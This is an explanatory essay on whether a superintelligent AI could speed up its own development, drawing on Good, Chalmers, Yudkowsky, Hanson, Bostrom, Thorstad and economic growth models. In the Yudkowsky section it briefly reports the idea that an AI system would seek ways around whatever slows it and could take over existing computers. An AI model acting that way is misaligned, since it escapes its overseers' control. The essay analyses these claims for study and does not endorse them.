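# Could a superintelligent AI accelerate its own capabilities? Self-improvement through software, chips, robots and batteries

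## The claim and the terms needed to follow it

A superintelligence is an AI system that far surpasses human experts, and large organisations of them, at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one. The claim is that such a system could speed up its own development, because designing AI is intellectual work, and so is designing the chips, machines and power supplies AI depends on. Each improvement would leave a more capable system, or more copies of it, to work on the next one. This is a feedback loop, a process whose output returns as an input.

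*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Google DeepMind, defines a superintelligence as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years to spend on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The system must also take a tenth of their time or less. A group that size is roughly a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, so a superintelligence would be a better chip designer than a chip company almost by definition. The definition doesn't specify how much faster chips would then improve, or whether each improvement would bring the next one sooner.

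An AI system could accelerate its own capabilities by, for example, writing a better training method, so that the next model is more capable even though it trains on the same chips. It could design a better chip, so that a data centre with the same number of chips does more calculations per second. It could design a robot that can build and run factories, including factories for chips and for more robots. Or it could invent a battery that keeps that robot working for longer between charges, so that each robot builds more in a day. The training method can improve a model without new hardware, while the battery can help only after its materials are mined, it is manufactured, and robots use it in their work.

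### What it means to improve an AI model

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these parameters. In the usual procedure, as Genewein and colleagues describe it, a model first learns to predict human-produced data such as text, and training adjusts the parameters slightly after each wrong prediction. Several stages of fine-tuning follow. Some use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. These later stages have begun to use as much computation as the first, or more. After training, the parameters stay fixed while people use the model. Each answer takes further computation, and models often do better on hard problems when they can reason at length before answering.

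Developing an AI model takes many experiments, often small training runs that test an idea before anyone uses it in a large run. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the human work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next.

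Compute is the computation available for training AI, running it and testing research ideas. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation it takes to reach a given level of performance, and it rises as methods improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

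Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that finds a method needing half the computation doubles its effective compute without buying a chip. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for the computation a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. The last factor is uncertain, since a newer estimate they cite is about six, which would raise the product to more than 22.

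"Improving" an AI model can mean getting a more capable model from the same compute, or getting the same capability from less compute. The second matters because if a model that does useful research needs half as much compute to run, its owner can run twice as many copies, which doubles the research workforce.

### Four routes back to better AI

A gain counts towards the loop only when it returns to AI capability, and the delay before it does so differs greatly between routes.

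| Route | What improves | How the gain returns to AI capability | One cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data, ways of using a trained model | The same chips give a more capable model, or run more copies of it, for the next round of research | Weeks to about three months |
| Chips | Chip designs and manufacturing processes | More compute for training and running the AI that designs the next chips | Many months |
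| Robots | Machines that mine, build and operate factories | More factories, and so more chips and more robots | Years |
| Batteries and power | Working time of robots, electricity for data centres | Robots build more per day, and the power supply can support more chips | Probably years |

The times for software, chips and robots are based on *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). Training a leading model takes about three months, and refining an existing one takes much less. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but a few new chips among millions of old ones make little difference. Davidson and colleagues estimate a doubling time of about twelve months for chips, meaning that it would take that long to make as many as already exist. They base this on recent growth in AI-chip revenue at NVIDIA, the leading supplier. The robot route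 starts slowly because new chip factories take years to build. These lags reflect today's pace, and AI might shorten them.

The entry for batteries is an inference. A new cell has to be mass-produced and installed in working robots before those robots can build anything extra, so the battery cycle can hardly be shorter than the robot cycle. Batteries also help an AI model only indirectly, by speeding up the robot route.

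If robots and automated factories can make more robots and factories, physical production can grow without being limited by the number of human workers. Accelerating growth of this kind is called an industrial explosion, and it depends little on better software. It would supply AI with more chips and power, and it would matter a great deal even if AI models had stopped improving.

### Three things called recursive self-improvement

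Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving AI systems, so that each generation helps to build a better one. In its strongest form, it needs no human work. People use the term differently. According to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), some leading companies count any AI feedback that helps improve models, while others count only AI that works on improving models with full autonomy. Three things need to be distinguished: AI that helps human researchers, AI that does all the research, and progress that accelerates on its own.

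AI already helps to develop new AI models. In the same Associated Press report, carried by Fortune, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. The help has since become much more substantial. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. An OpenAI employee cited in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) said that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with humans directing the experiments.

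AI will not necessarily do everything soon, because research is a chain of different tasks, and a system can excel at most of them but be poor at one that matters. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure that August. Any of these tasks could be a bottleneck, an input that limits the whole process because more of the other inputs cannot replace it. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review began to hold up the work once Claude was writing most of the company's code.

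What AI could do also differs from what a company lets it do. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost and without human help. People might still do the work because of regulation or because organisations change slowly.

Full automation does not guarantee acceleration, because research tends to have diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement takes more effort than the last. Suppose AI does all the research and one improvement doubles the amount of research it can do in a month. If the next improvement of the same size takes three times as much work, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows down even though no human is holding it up. If it takes only one and a half times as much work, it arrives in three quarters of the time, and progress speeds up. Davidson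 and colleagues therefore expect progress to jump in speed when AI first takes over a loop, and then to accelerate or slow down depending on how strong the loop is. I. J. Good, the mathematician who put forward the classic argument in 1965, thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues reply that diminishing returns or bottlenecks may prevent it.

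Economists describe the strength of such links with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If 1% more research effort makes progress 0.5% faster, the elasticity is 0.5. Whether a loop accelerates depends on the elasticities of its links, according to a short formula.

Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. AI has improved very quickly in recent years, but companies have also multiplied their hardware spending by about two and a half each year, and progress that depends on ever larger purchases is not self-sustaining. The definition requires the human workforce only to stop growing, not to disappear, so a laboratory with a constant staff could in principle see self-sustaining acceleration before it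 had automated everything. The three things therefore do not have to arrive in a fixed order.

### What changes, and when the loop begins

Genewein and colleagues use "self" only in a structural sense, for a process that acts on itself, so the term does not require a machine that rewrites its own mind. Because the parameters of today's models stay frozen after training, a model that discovers a better training method makes its successor smarter, not itself. Anthropic also defines recursive self-improvement in terms of an AI system that designs and develops its own successor.

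A system can still change itself in more modest ways, such as by writing software tools and notes for later use. It can also learn from its own output. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, searched ahead to find better moves than its network would have picked alone, then trained the network on the results. By repeating this, it reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go without anyone redesigning it. In practice, a tool differs from a successor mainly in how soon it helps. A tool is useful as soon as it works, whereas a successor first needs a training run and perhaps new chips.

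A self-improvement loop can affect takeoff speed, which is how long AI takes to go from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, only if it begins before superintelligence exists. Good described a loop that begins with a machine already far beyond any human, and the title question is often put that way. Genewein and colleagues think that weak loops are arguably running now, and that systems no better than human researchers could still speed up research by being numerous and fast. In that case the loop would help produce the superintelligence that later takes part in it.

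Evidence about one case is of limited use in judging the other. Even if today's models fail to start an acceleration, a far more capable system might still do so, provided that people reached superintelligence some other way, such as by using much more compute. An early self-improvement loop would also use up some of the easier improvements before any superintelligence could look for them.

### Weak, middling and strong versions

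The weak version of the claim is that AI contributes to its own improvement. This is true today but not very informative on its own. Cunningham and colleagues point out that, on a loose enough definition, almost any technology in history has contributed to its own improvement.

The middle version of the claim is that the acceleration sustains itself. Whether it does depends on how strong the feedback loops are, so counting how much code AI writes can't settle the question. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues in September 2026 suggests that the loops were not yet strong enough, though they appeared to be getting stronger.

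The strong version of the claim is that AI would reach superintelligence within months of taking over AI research. Many people mean this by an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise of AI capability to far above the human level, driven by AI improving AI. Some economists, including Cunningham and colleagues, reserve the term for a much stricter condition, growth that becomes infinite in finite time.

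The middle version of the claim can be true and the strong one false, because self-sustaining acceleration could start slowly and take many years to produce anything dramatic. Less obviously, the strong version can be true and the middle one false. Davidson and colleagues note that replacing human researchers with AI might speed up progress so much that capability soared even if the pace never rose again.

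Forecasts about AI building AI are easy to misread because automating AI development may not speed it up. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Someone could accept this estimate of automation and still expect the successor after that to take just as long. Serious opinion varies widely. Davidson and colleagues think that the shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress could take from months to decades, and that the pace of progress could rise twofold or a hundredfold along the way.

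## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Good (1966), in *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. (Later writers usually date the paper to 1965.) Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would follow. The machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Many quotations leave out this condition, which appears in the longer passage on the e-book site Bookmate.

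With the gaps filled in, the argument has five premises:

1. Designing machines, including AI systems, is intellectual work.
2. A superintelligence does this work better than people do.
3. The machines it designs are better designers still.
4. The gains from one generation to the next do not shrink to nothing.
5. Nothing outside the sequence, such as a shortage of materials or a decision to stop, brings it to a halt.

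Good stated premise 1 and derived premise 2 from his definition. Even that derivation has a gap, because his definition only requires the machine to outperform individuals, and no individual designs a modern chip or AI model alone. A machine slightly better than the best engineer might still be worse at design than a company of ten thousand engineers. Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence closes this gap by requiring the system to outperform whole organisations.

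Good stated only half of premise 3, saying that the new machines would be better but not that they would be better at design. He left out premises 4 and 5 and wrote "unquestionably" in their place.

He also didn't say how long each step would take. A sequence of ever better machines could go on forever and still be slow, if each machine took longer to build than the last. Some later versions of the argument specify the timing. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years of research work, and that AI systems do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, which would fit infinitely many doublings into four years. That is physically impossible. Toby Ord shows, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, that growth towards infinity also requires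 the time per generation to fall rapidly towards zero. He expects faster-than-exponential progress to end once that time can't get any shorter.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's few sentences into a formal argument in *The Singularity*. He uses "AI" for a system of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. These timescales make his conclusion much more cautious than most claims about an intelligence explosion.

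Chalmers offers two arguments for human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to simulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. For the step to AI+, he relies on an "extendible method", one that its users can easily improve to get a more intelligent system. Machine learning is extendible, unlike having children, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

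The step from AI+ to AI++ restates Good's argument as a mathematical induction. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its creators. If being 10% more intelligent makes it at least 10% better at creating intelligent systems, it can create a system at least 10% more intelligent than itself. That system can do the same, and so on. After 49 generations, intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold.

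All of this depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis plays the same role in the argument as premises 3 and 4 combined. Without it, the gains might halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Each machine would still be better than the one before, but even after infinitely many improvements, the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

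Chalmers weakens the thesis to make it easier to accept. It has to hold only for one type of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. It can also be about an ability other than intelligence, such as programming, if having more of that ability makes a system proportionately better at building systems that have it. But then the explosion may stay confined to programming. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. It matters for the physical routes to better AI because a system that became vastly better at writing training code might not become much better at battery chemistry.

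Chalmers's version of premise 5 is the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest, or a deliberate effort to stop them. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, but he expects the available energy to last for many generations of AI+. He thinks motives are the most likely defeater. People might forbid the research, or an AI+ might decline to build a successor because its designers made it that way or because it saw that a successor was not in its interest.

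### Is the proportionality thesis true?

Chalmers's main evidence is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He regards the difference in their design ability as relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. He infers that small differences in ability can produce large differences in what people design, so a 10% gain in ability might well lead to a gain of more than 10% in the next generation.

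As Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the Turing example is thin support for a thesis that has to hold over dozens of generations. It is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also blurs the line between intelligence and design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design anything comparable. And if Turing designed a computer while other people designed nothing, it is odd to call the difference in their design ability small.

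In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that nobody had focused on it. He also repeated a parody of the argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. It defines a superteacher as a teacher who surpasses all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion.

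Nobody expects a teaching explosion, so Good's reasoning can't be enough on its own. The parody probably fails at premise 4, because pupils' human brains limit how much they can gain from better teaching, whereas AI designers can change the learning system itself. That removes only one reason for the gains to shrink, and there may be others.

### Yudkowsky on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats premise 4 as a question about returns on investment. He asks what happens when a system spends its thinking on getting faster computers or better algorithms, which then let it do more thinking. The process grows if each unit of thinking invested this way yields more than one unit in return, and dies out if it yields less.

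He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in a reactor leads to an average of k new neutrons, and the reaction grows exponentially if k is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor ran at a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released late, and without them k would have been below 1. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

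The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on the delay as well as the return. This is why Yudkowsky stresses that an AI system could rewrite its software or take over more existing computers before anyone had built a new chip factory. He says the reactor is only an illustration, since uranium is not intelligent. He adds that this difference favours an explosion, because an intelligent system, unlike uranium held back by control rods, will look for ways around whatever is slowing it down.

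Yudkowsky describes three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", each equal gain in performance takes many times more computation than the last, so millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than a single copy. In an "intelligence combustion", returns are just high enough for steady exponential growth, as in the world economy, and AI gradually raises the growth rate. In an "intelligence explosion", returns are well above break-even and come quickly.

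His case for the explosion starts with human evolution, which did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If better brains had become exponentially harder to find, each major step should have taken far longer than the one before. He calls this comparison incredibly oversimplified but says a more careful analysis reaches roughly the same conclusion. In *New report*, his summary of the paper, he also takes the growth of hominid brains as evidence that extra brain size was becoming more useful, presumably because the wiring had improved.

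Yudkowsky then points out that people invented farming, science and computers but could never use these advances to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. He argues that an AI system could make equivalent changes to itself, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than any in human history.

The evolutionary evidence counts against the fizzle, at least between early hominids and modern humans. It can't show what happens above that range, where a superintelligence would be working. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom also raised a selection effect in their commentary on Chalmers. Only species that evolved intelligence can look back on how it happened, so human ancestry may make the process look easier than it usually is.

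### Hanson on many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson draws a different lesson from the same evolutionary history. In a passage reproduced in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), he argues that human and primate brains differ only modestly. He thinks humans pulled ahead mainly by sharing culture, and that a small change in the brain may have been enough to cross the threshold for doing so. If so, the human takeover of the planet is weak evidence about how much a better brain helps. It may be even weaker evidence about AI models, which train on human culture from the start and so can't cross the same threshold again.

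Hanson argues mainly against what he calls a local explosion, in which a small team finds a powerful new design for its AI system, the system uses it to find more, and within days to months it outgrows the rest of the world economy combined. In his view, overall system design had made only a modest difference in sixty years of AI research, algorithms seemed to improve mainly because hardware did, and most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he sees intelligence as a large collection of fairly specific tools, and expects it to improve through "lots of little things", as organisms and industries do. In a later comment, quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he objects that a sudden local takeoff requires innovation to be far lumpier than it has been, even in machine learning.

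Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. When a reader complained that Hanson's citations don't support such strong statements, Muehlhauser "definitely" agreed. The year after the book appeared, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it made much more than a modest difference. But they published it, and competitors were soon using it too, which fits Hanson's expectation that a big innovation would not stay with one team for long.

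Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this for years, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects much of the argument. They disagree mostly about whether the gains would go to one system or be spread across many. If progress consists of thousands of small innovations by thousands of organisations, no single system can improve itself fast enough to leave the others behind. The whole field could still accelerate, because AI systems can produce small innovations in large numbers. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson has predicted that machine labour could make the world economy double in a month to a year. Hanson does challenge the general argument at one point, saying that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work. If he is right, each generation may gain only a little even if premises 2 and 3 are true.

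### Bostrom's formula

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument into a formula. *Superintelligence 6*, an online summary of the relevant chapter, gives it as:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or how much effort one more unit of intelligence takes. Once an AI system does the research on itself, effort rises with its intelligence. Suppose the two rise in proportion. What happens next depends on the resistance:

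- If resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.
- If resistance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount each year.
- If resistance falls as intelligence rises, so that doubling intelligence halves the resistance, intelligence becomes infinite in finite time.

Premise 4 is thus a claim about how resistance changes. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) argues that resistance rises. The paper considers predicting the world from data, which it treats as part of any intelligent work. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. But its calculations can't be more than perfectly accurate or run faster than the hardware allows, and it has no intelligent way to improve the assumptions it holds before seeing any data. Further gains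 then require new hardware or new data, both of which have to come from the outside world.

These limits are real, but the argument doesn't establish how far away they are. Cunningham and colleagues report gains in algorithmic efficiency which show that software can't have been close to its limits in 2019. Benthall's conclusion also applies mainly to a system that can only rewrite its own code. A superintelligence that designs chips and runs experiments would be working on the two things he leaves open, though building chips and running experiments take time.

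Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low resistance. Developers could feed a system much more data, run it on more hardware, or find a single missing insight. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 6*, a reader objected that unused data and hardware offer only one-off gains, which have probably been used up already. The case for a fast rise would then have to rest on a huge increase in effort. Thorstad finds it plausible that more data and hardware will help, but sees no reason to expect an explosion from them. He thinks the appeal to a missing insight merely restates the hope that an explosion is possible.

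Bostrom's argument for growth that becomes infinite requires resistance to fall as intelligence rises. His evidence is Moore's law, the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. He suggests that, with software progress included, computer systems have doubled in capability about every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Each doubling is a bigger absolute gain than the last, so the same effort must have produced larger and larger gains, which means that resistance was falling. Growth explodes once the system's own growing intelligence supplies the effort.

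Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant. Research effort on semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 to keep Moore's law going. He concludes that resistance was rising, but that doesn't follow if progress is measured in transistors. Doubling every two years over that period multiplies the number of transistors by about three million, so the effort per added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, Bostrom's formula would still give an explosion.

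Thorstad's other objection, that intelligence is not proportional to the number of transistors, is much stronger. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold from 1972 to 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, where exponentially more computation produced only linear gains in performance. On those scales, each further unit of intelligence takes much more computation than the last, and growth under the formula slows down.

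But the scales are partly a matter of convention. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers noted that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. His remedy is to use only measures that fit ordinary intuitions about intelligence, but intuition is a poor guide to whether one system is twice as intelligent as another. It is better to measure how much useful research a system can do in a month and how much research the next improvement takes, because the feedback loop depends on these quantities.

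### Thorstad's wider case and the replies

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he rejects a long period of accelerating growth that carries them far beyond it. He argues that such growth is rare, so believing in it requires unusually strong evidence, which past growth alone can't provide. For example, a well-known 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

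Thorstad's most general argument is against premise 4. Research is like fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and every later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Thorstad adds that the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them, so replacing human researchers with AI doesn't remove the difficulty.

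Ideas are getting harder to find, but in an AI feedback loop each discovery also adds to the research effort, so progress can still speed up. The drug industry has no such loop, because a new drug doesn't help discover the next one. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns. The dispute over premise 4 is therefore about whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

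In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) reply to Thorstad and other critics by pointing to evidence from machine learning that strong growth is plausible and modelling the conditions under which it would occur. By default, they assume that doubling effective compute doubles the number of AI researchers, and so the research effort. A reader of their announcement objected that copies of one AI system are not like different people, who bring different training and ideas. One of the two replied by asking what would happen if a top laboratory could duplicate Ava, an imaginary star researcher. Her copies could retrain and develop their own ideas, while each additional engineer the laboratory hired would on average be less talented than Ava. The reader accepted the argument for a few copies, but predicted that a company staffed entirely by Avas would become a "groupthink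 factory" because they would share all her blind spots.

The objection about blind spots has some merit, but it is less damaging for a superintelligence than for a copied human. Its developers could train several versions differently, and much of AI research consists of separate experiments that even identical researchers can divide among themselves. Still, a million copies might accomplish much less than a million good researchers, which would weaken premise 4 even if ideas became no harder to find.

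Thorstad next objects that one slow step can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays as it was, the whole process is only ten times faster. Mining, factory construction and power generation are all hard to speed up a thousandfold. The arithmetic is correct, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year. A bottleneck of this kind doesn't prevent a large increase in pace, though it eventually stops the pace from rising further unless the slow step speeds up too.

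Finally, physical limits bear on premise 5. Transistors are already about ten atoms across, and packing more of them together makes chips harder to power and cool. Chalmers agrees that physics must end the process somewhere, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the maximum possible intelligence. Both points can be right, since a limit on today's transistors is not a limit on every possible computer. It could still cause a long delay while someone develops a replacement.

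Thorstad's case is stronger against claims that require more growth. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* assesses the philosophers' criticisms and similarly rates the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities enough to matter for safety. Thorstad himself allows that diminishing returns may be no serious threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

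## When a feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

Economists modelled the race between research effort and the difficulty of finding new ideas long before anyone applied such models to AI. Much of the later work on AI starts from Charles Jones's model in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Many growth models of the time implied that a larger research workforce makes technology grow faster, but the historical record of industrialised countries contradicted them.

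### Research without AI

In this model, the pace of discovery depends on how many people do research and on how much they have already discovered. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI by letting algorithmic efficiency, written A, stand for past discoveries. Call the amount that research adds to A in a month "new progress". The growth rate is new progress divided by A, so if A is 100 and researchers add 10 in a month, the growth rate is 10% a month. Leaving out a constant, the model is:

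New progress = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers, and the exponents are elasticities. A 1% rise in L raises new progress by about λ%, where λ is at most 1 because people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. A 1% rise in past progress, A, directly changes new progress by about (1 − β)%. Past discoveries can raise this exponent by giving researchers better tools, or lower it by using up the easy ideas.

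Suppose the direct elasticity is 0.4, the number of researchers stays constant, and A rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. New progress rises by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, so researchers now add 25 a month instead of 10. The monthly growth rate still falls from 10% to 2.5%, because A has grown faster than the amount they add.

To get back to 10% a month, the field would need four times as many researchers, or more if they duplicate each other's work. Technology can keep growing at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing, which is why long-run growth in Jones's model depends on population growth.

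### Adding AI to the research

Cunningham and colleagues add AI capability as a further input to research. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency makes models 0.8% more capable, and a 1% rise in capability increases new progress by 0.5%. A 1% rise in efficiency then adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4% to new progress through AI capability. The rise in efficiency also adds 0.4% directly, for a total of 0.8%.

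That is still not enough for acceleration. Because the growth rate is new progress divided by A, a 1% rise in A makes the growth rate rise only if new progress goes up by more than 1%. With human staff and chips held constant, progress therefore accelerates if:

Direct elasticity + (elasticity of new progress to capability × elasticity of capability to efficiency) > 1

The table applies this test to four cases, all with a direct elasticity of 0.4.

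| AI loop | Total | Growth rate after a tenfold advance | Time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 25% of its former value | 1.52 times the last |
| 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.8 | 63% | 1.15 times the last |
| 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 | 1.0 | 100% | Same as the last |
| 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 1.12 | 132% | 0.92 times the last |

If the total is below 1, growth fades. Efficiency keeps rising in this model, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. A total of exactly 1 gives steady exponential growth, but this is unlikely because the elasticities would have to add up to exactly that value. If the total is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the acceleration sustains itself.

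An accelerating loop can still be slow for a long time. With a total of 1.12, if the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes nearly six months. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value only after about 28 doublings, which take more than eleven years. If the total stayed at 1.12, infinitely many more doublings would follow within the next fifteen months. A loop only slightly above the threshold would look like ordinary progress for years, and the extreme acceleration would depend on the elasticities holding over an enormous range.

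The test's result also does not depend on the scale used to measure capability. Changing the scale changes both elasticities in the AI loop, but in opposite directions, so their product stays the same. Efficiency has a natural unit, the amount of computation saved.

The capability in this loop is the ability to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish it from the broader capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Those may improve much more slowly if, for example, there is little data to train them on, so Chalmers's correlation obstacle can arise here too.

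### Why other industries fall below the threshold

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms, and found it falling sharply in all of them. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The research effort needed to keep up that pace has risen 18-fold since the early 1970s. If twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, a workforce the size of the one in the early 1970s would now need about 36 years for each doubling.

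Effort had to rise 18-fold to keep the growth rate constant while the number of transistors grew three-million-fold. Three million to the power of 0.194 is about 18, so β is about 0.19 and the direct elasticity is roughly 0.8, below 1 even in an industry famous for its rapid progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that the elasticity is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that it is also below 1 for past progress in software and AI algorithms unless a further feedback loop is added.

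But these measurements mostly capture the direct elasticity, because in most industries, including drugs, the product contributes little to the research. Chips are a partial exception, since engineers design them on computers, so the 0.8 may already include a weak loop. The findings of Bloom and colleagues show that the direct effect alone isn't enough for AI, but not how much AI systems doing research would add to it.

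Human population growth is one feedback loop that accelerated. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that more people meant more farmers and also more people who could think of better ways to farm, so food production more than doubled when the population doubled. The population was about 200 million in the year 0. It took 1,100 years to double, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

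They test whether progress can accelerate by asking how many times the technology doubles when the total research ever done doubles. The number must be more than one for progress to accelerate. When AI does all the research and doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, this is the same test as the one above. The loop then contributes λ, so the total is 1 − β + λ, which exceeds 1 whenever λ is greater than β.

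Population growth has stopped accelerating. As people grew richer, they had fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra people. One elasticity in the loop fell, and the same can happen in an AI loop.

### Growth spurts and low ceilings

AI will probably help with some parts of AI development much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster, and less where checking takes many, such as designing a new model architecture. This unevenness can cause growth to speed up only temporarily.

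Suppose that building a model involves two tasks that each use 1 unit of computation, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that task's computation to a tenth, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1, and overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. If AI cuts it to a hundredth, the factor is 1.98. Even if the task needed no computation, the other would still use 1 unit, so efficiency would only double.

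The elasticity falls as the task becomes more efficient. At first, making the task 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%, because the task accounts for half the cost. After a tenfold improvement it accounts for 9% of the cost, and after a hundredfold improvement for 1%. Every loop that runs through this task weakens in the same proportion. The total can therefore start above 1 and fall below it while AI is still getting better at the task. The spurt then ends unless AI starts to speed up the other task too.

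The maximum size of the spurt depends on the share of the cost that AI can't reduce. If that share is 1% instead of half, efficiency can rise a hundredfold before the spurt runs out. So even a temporary acceleration could be very large.

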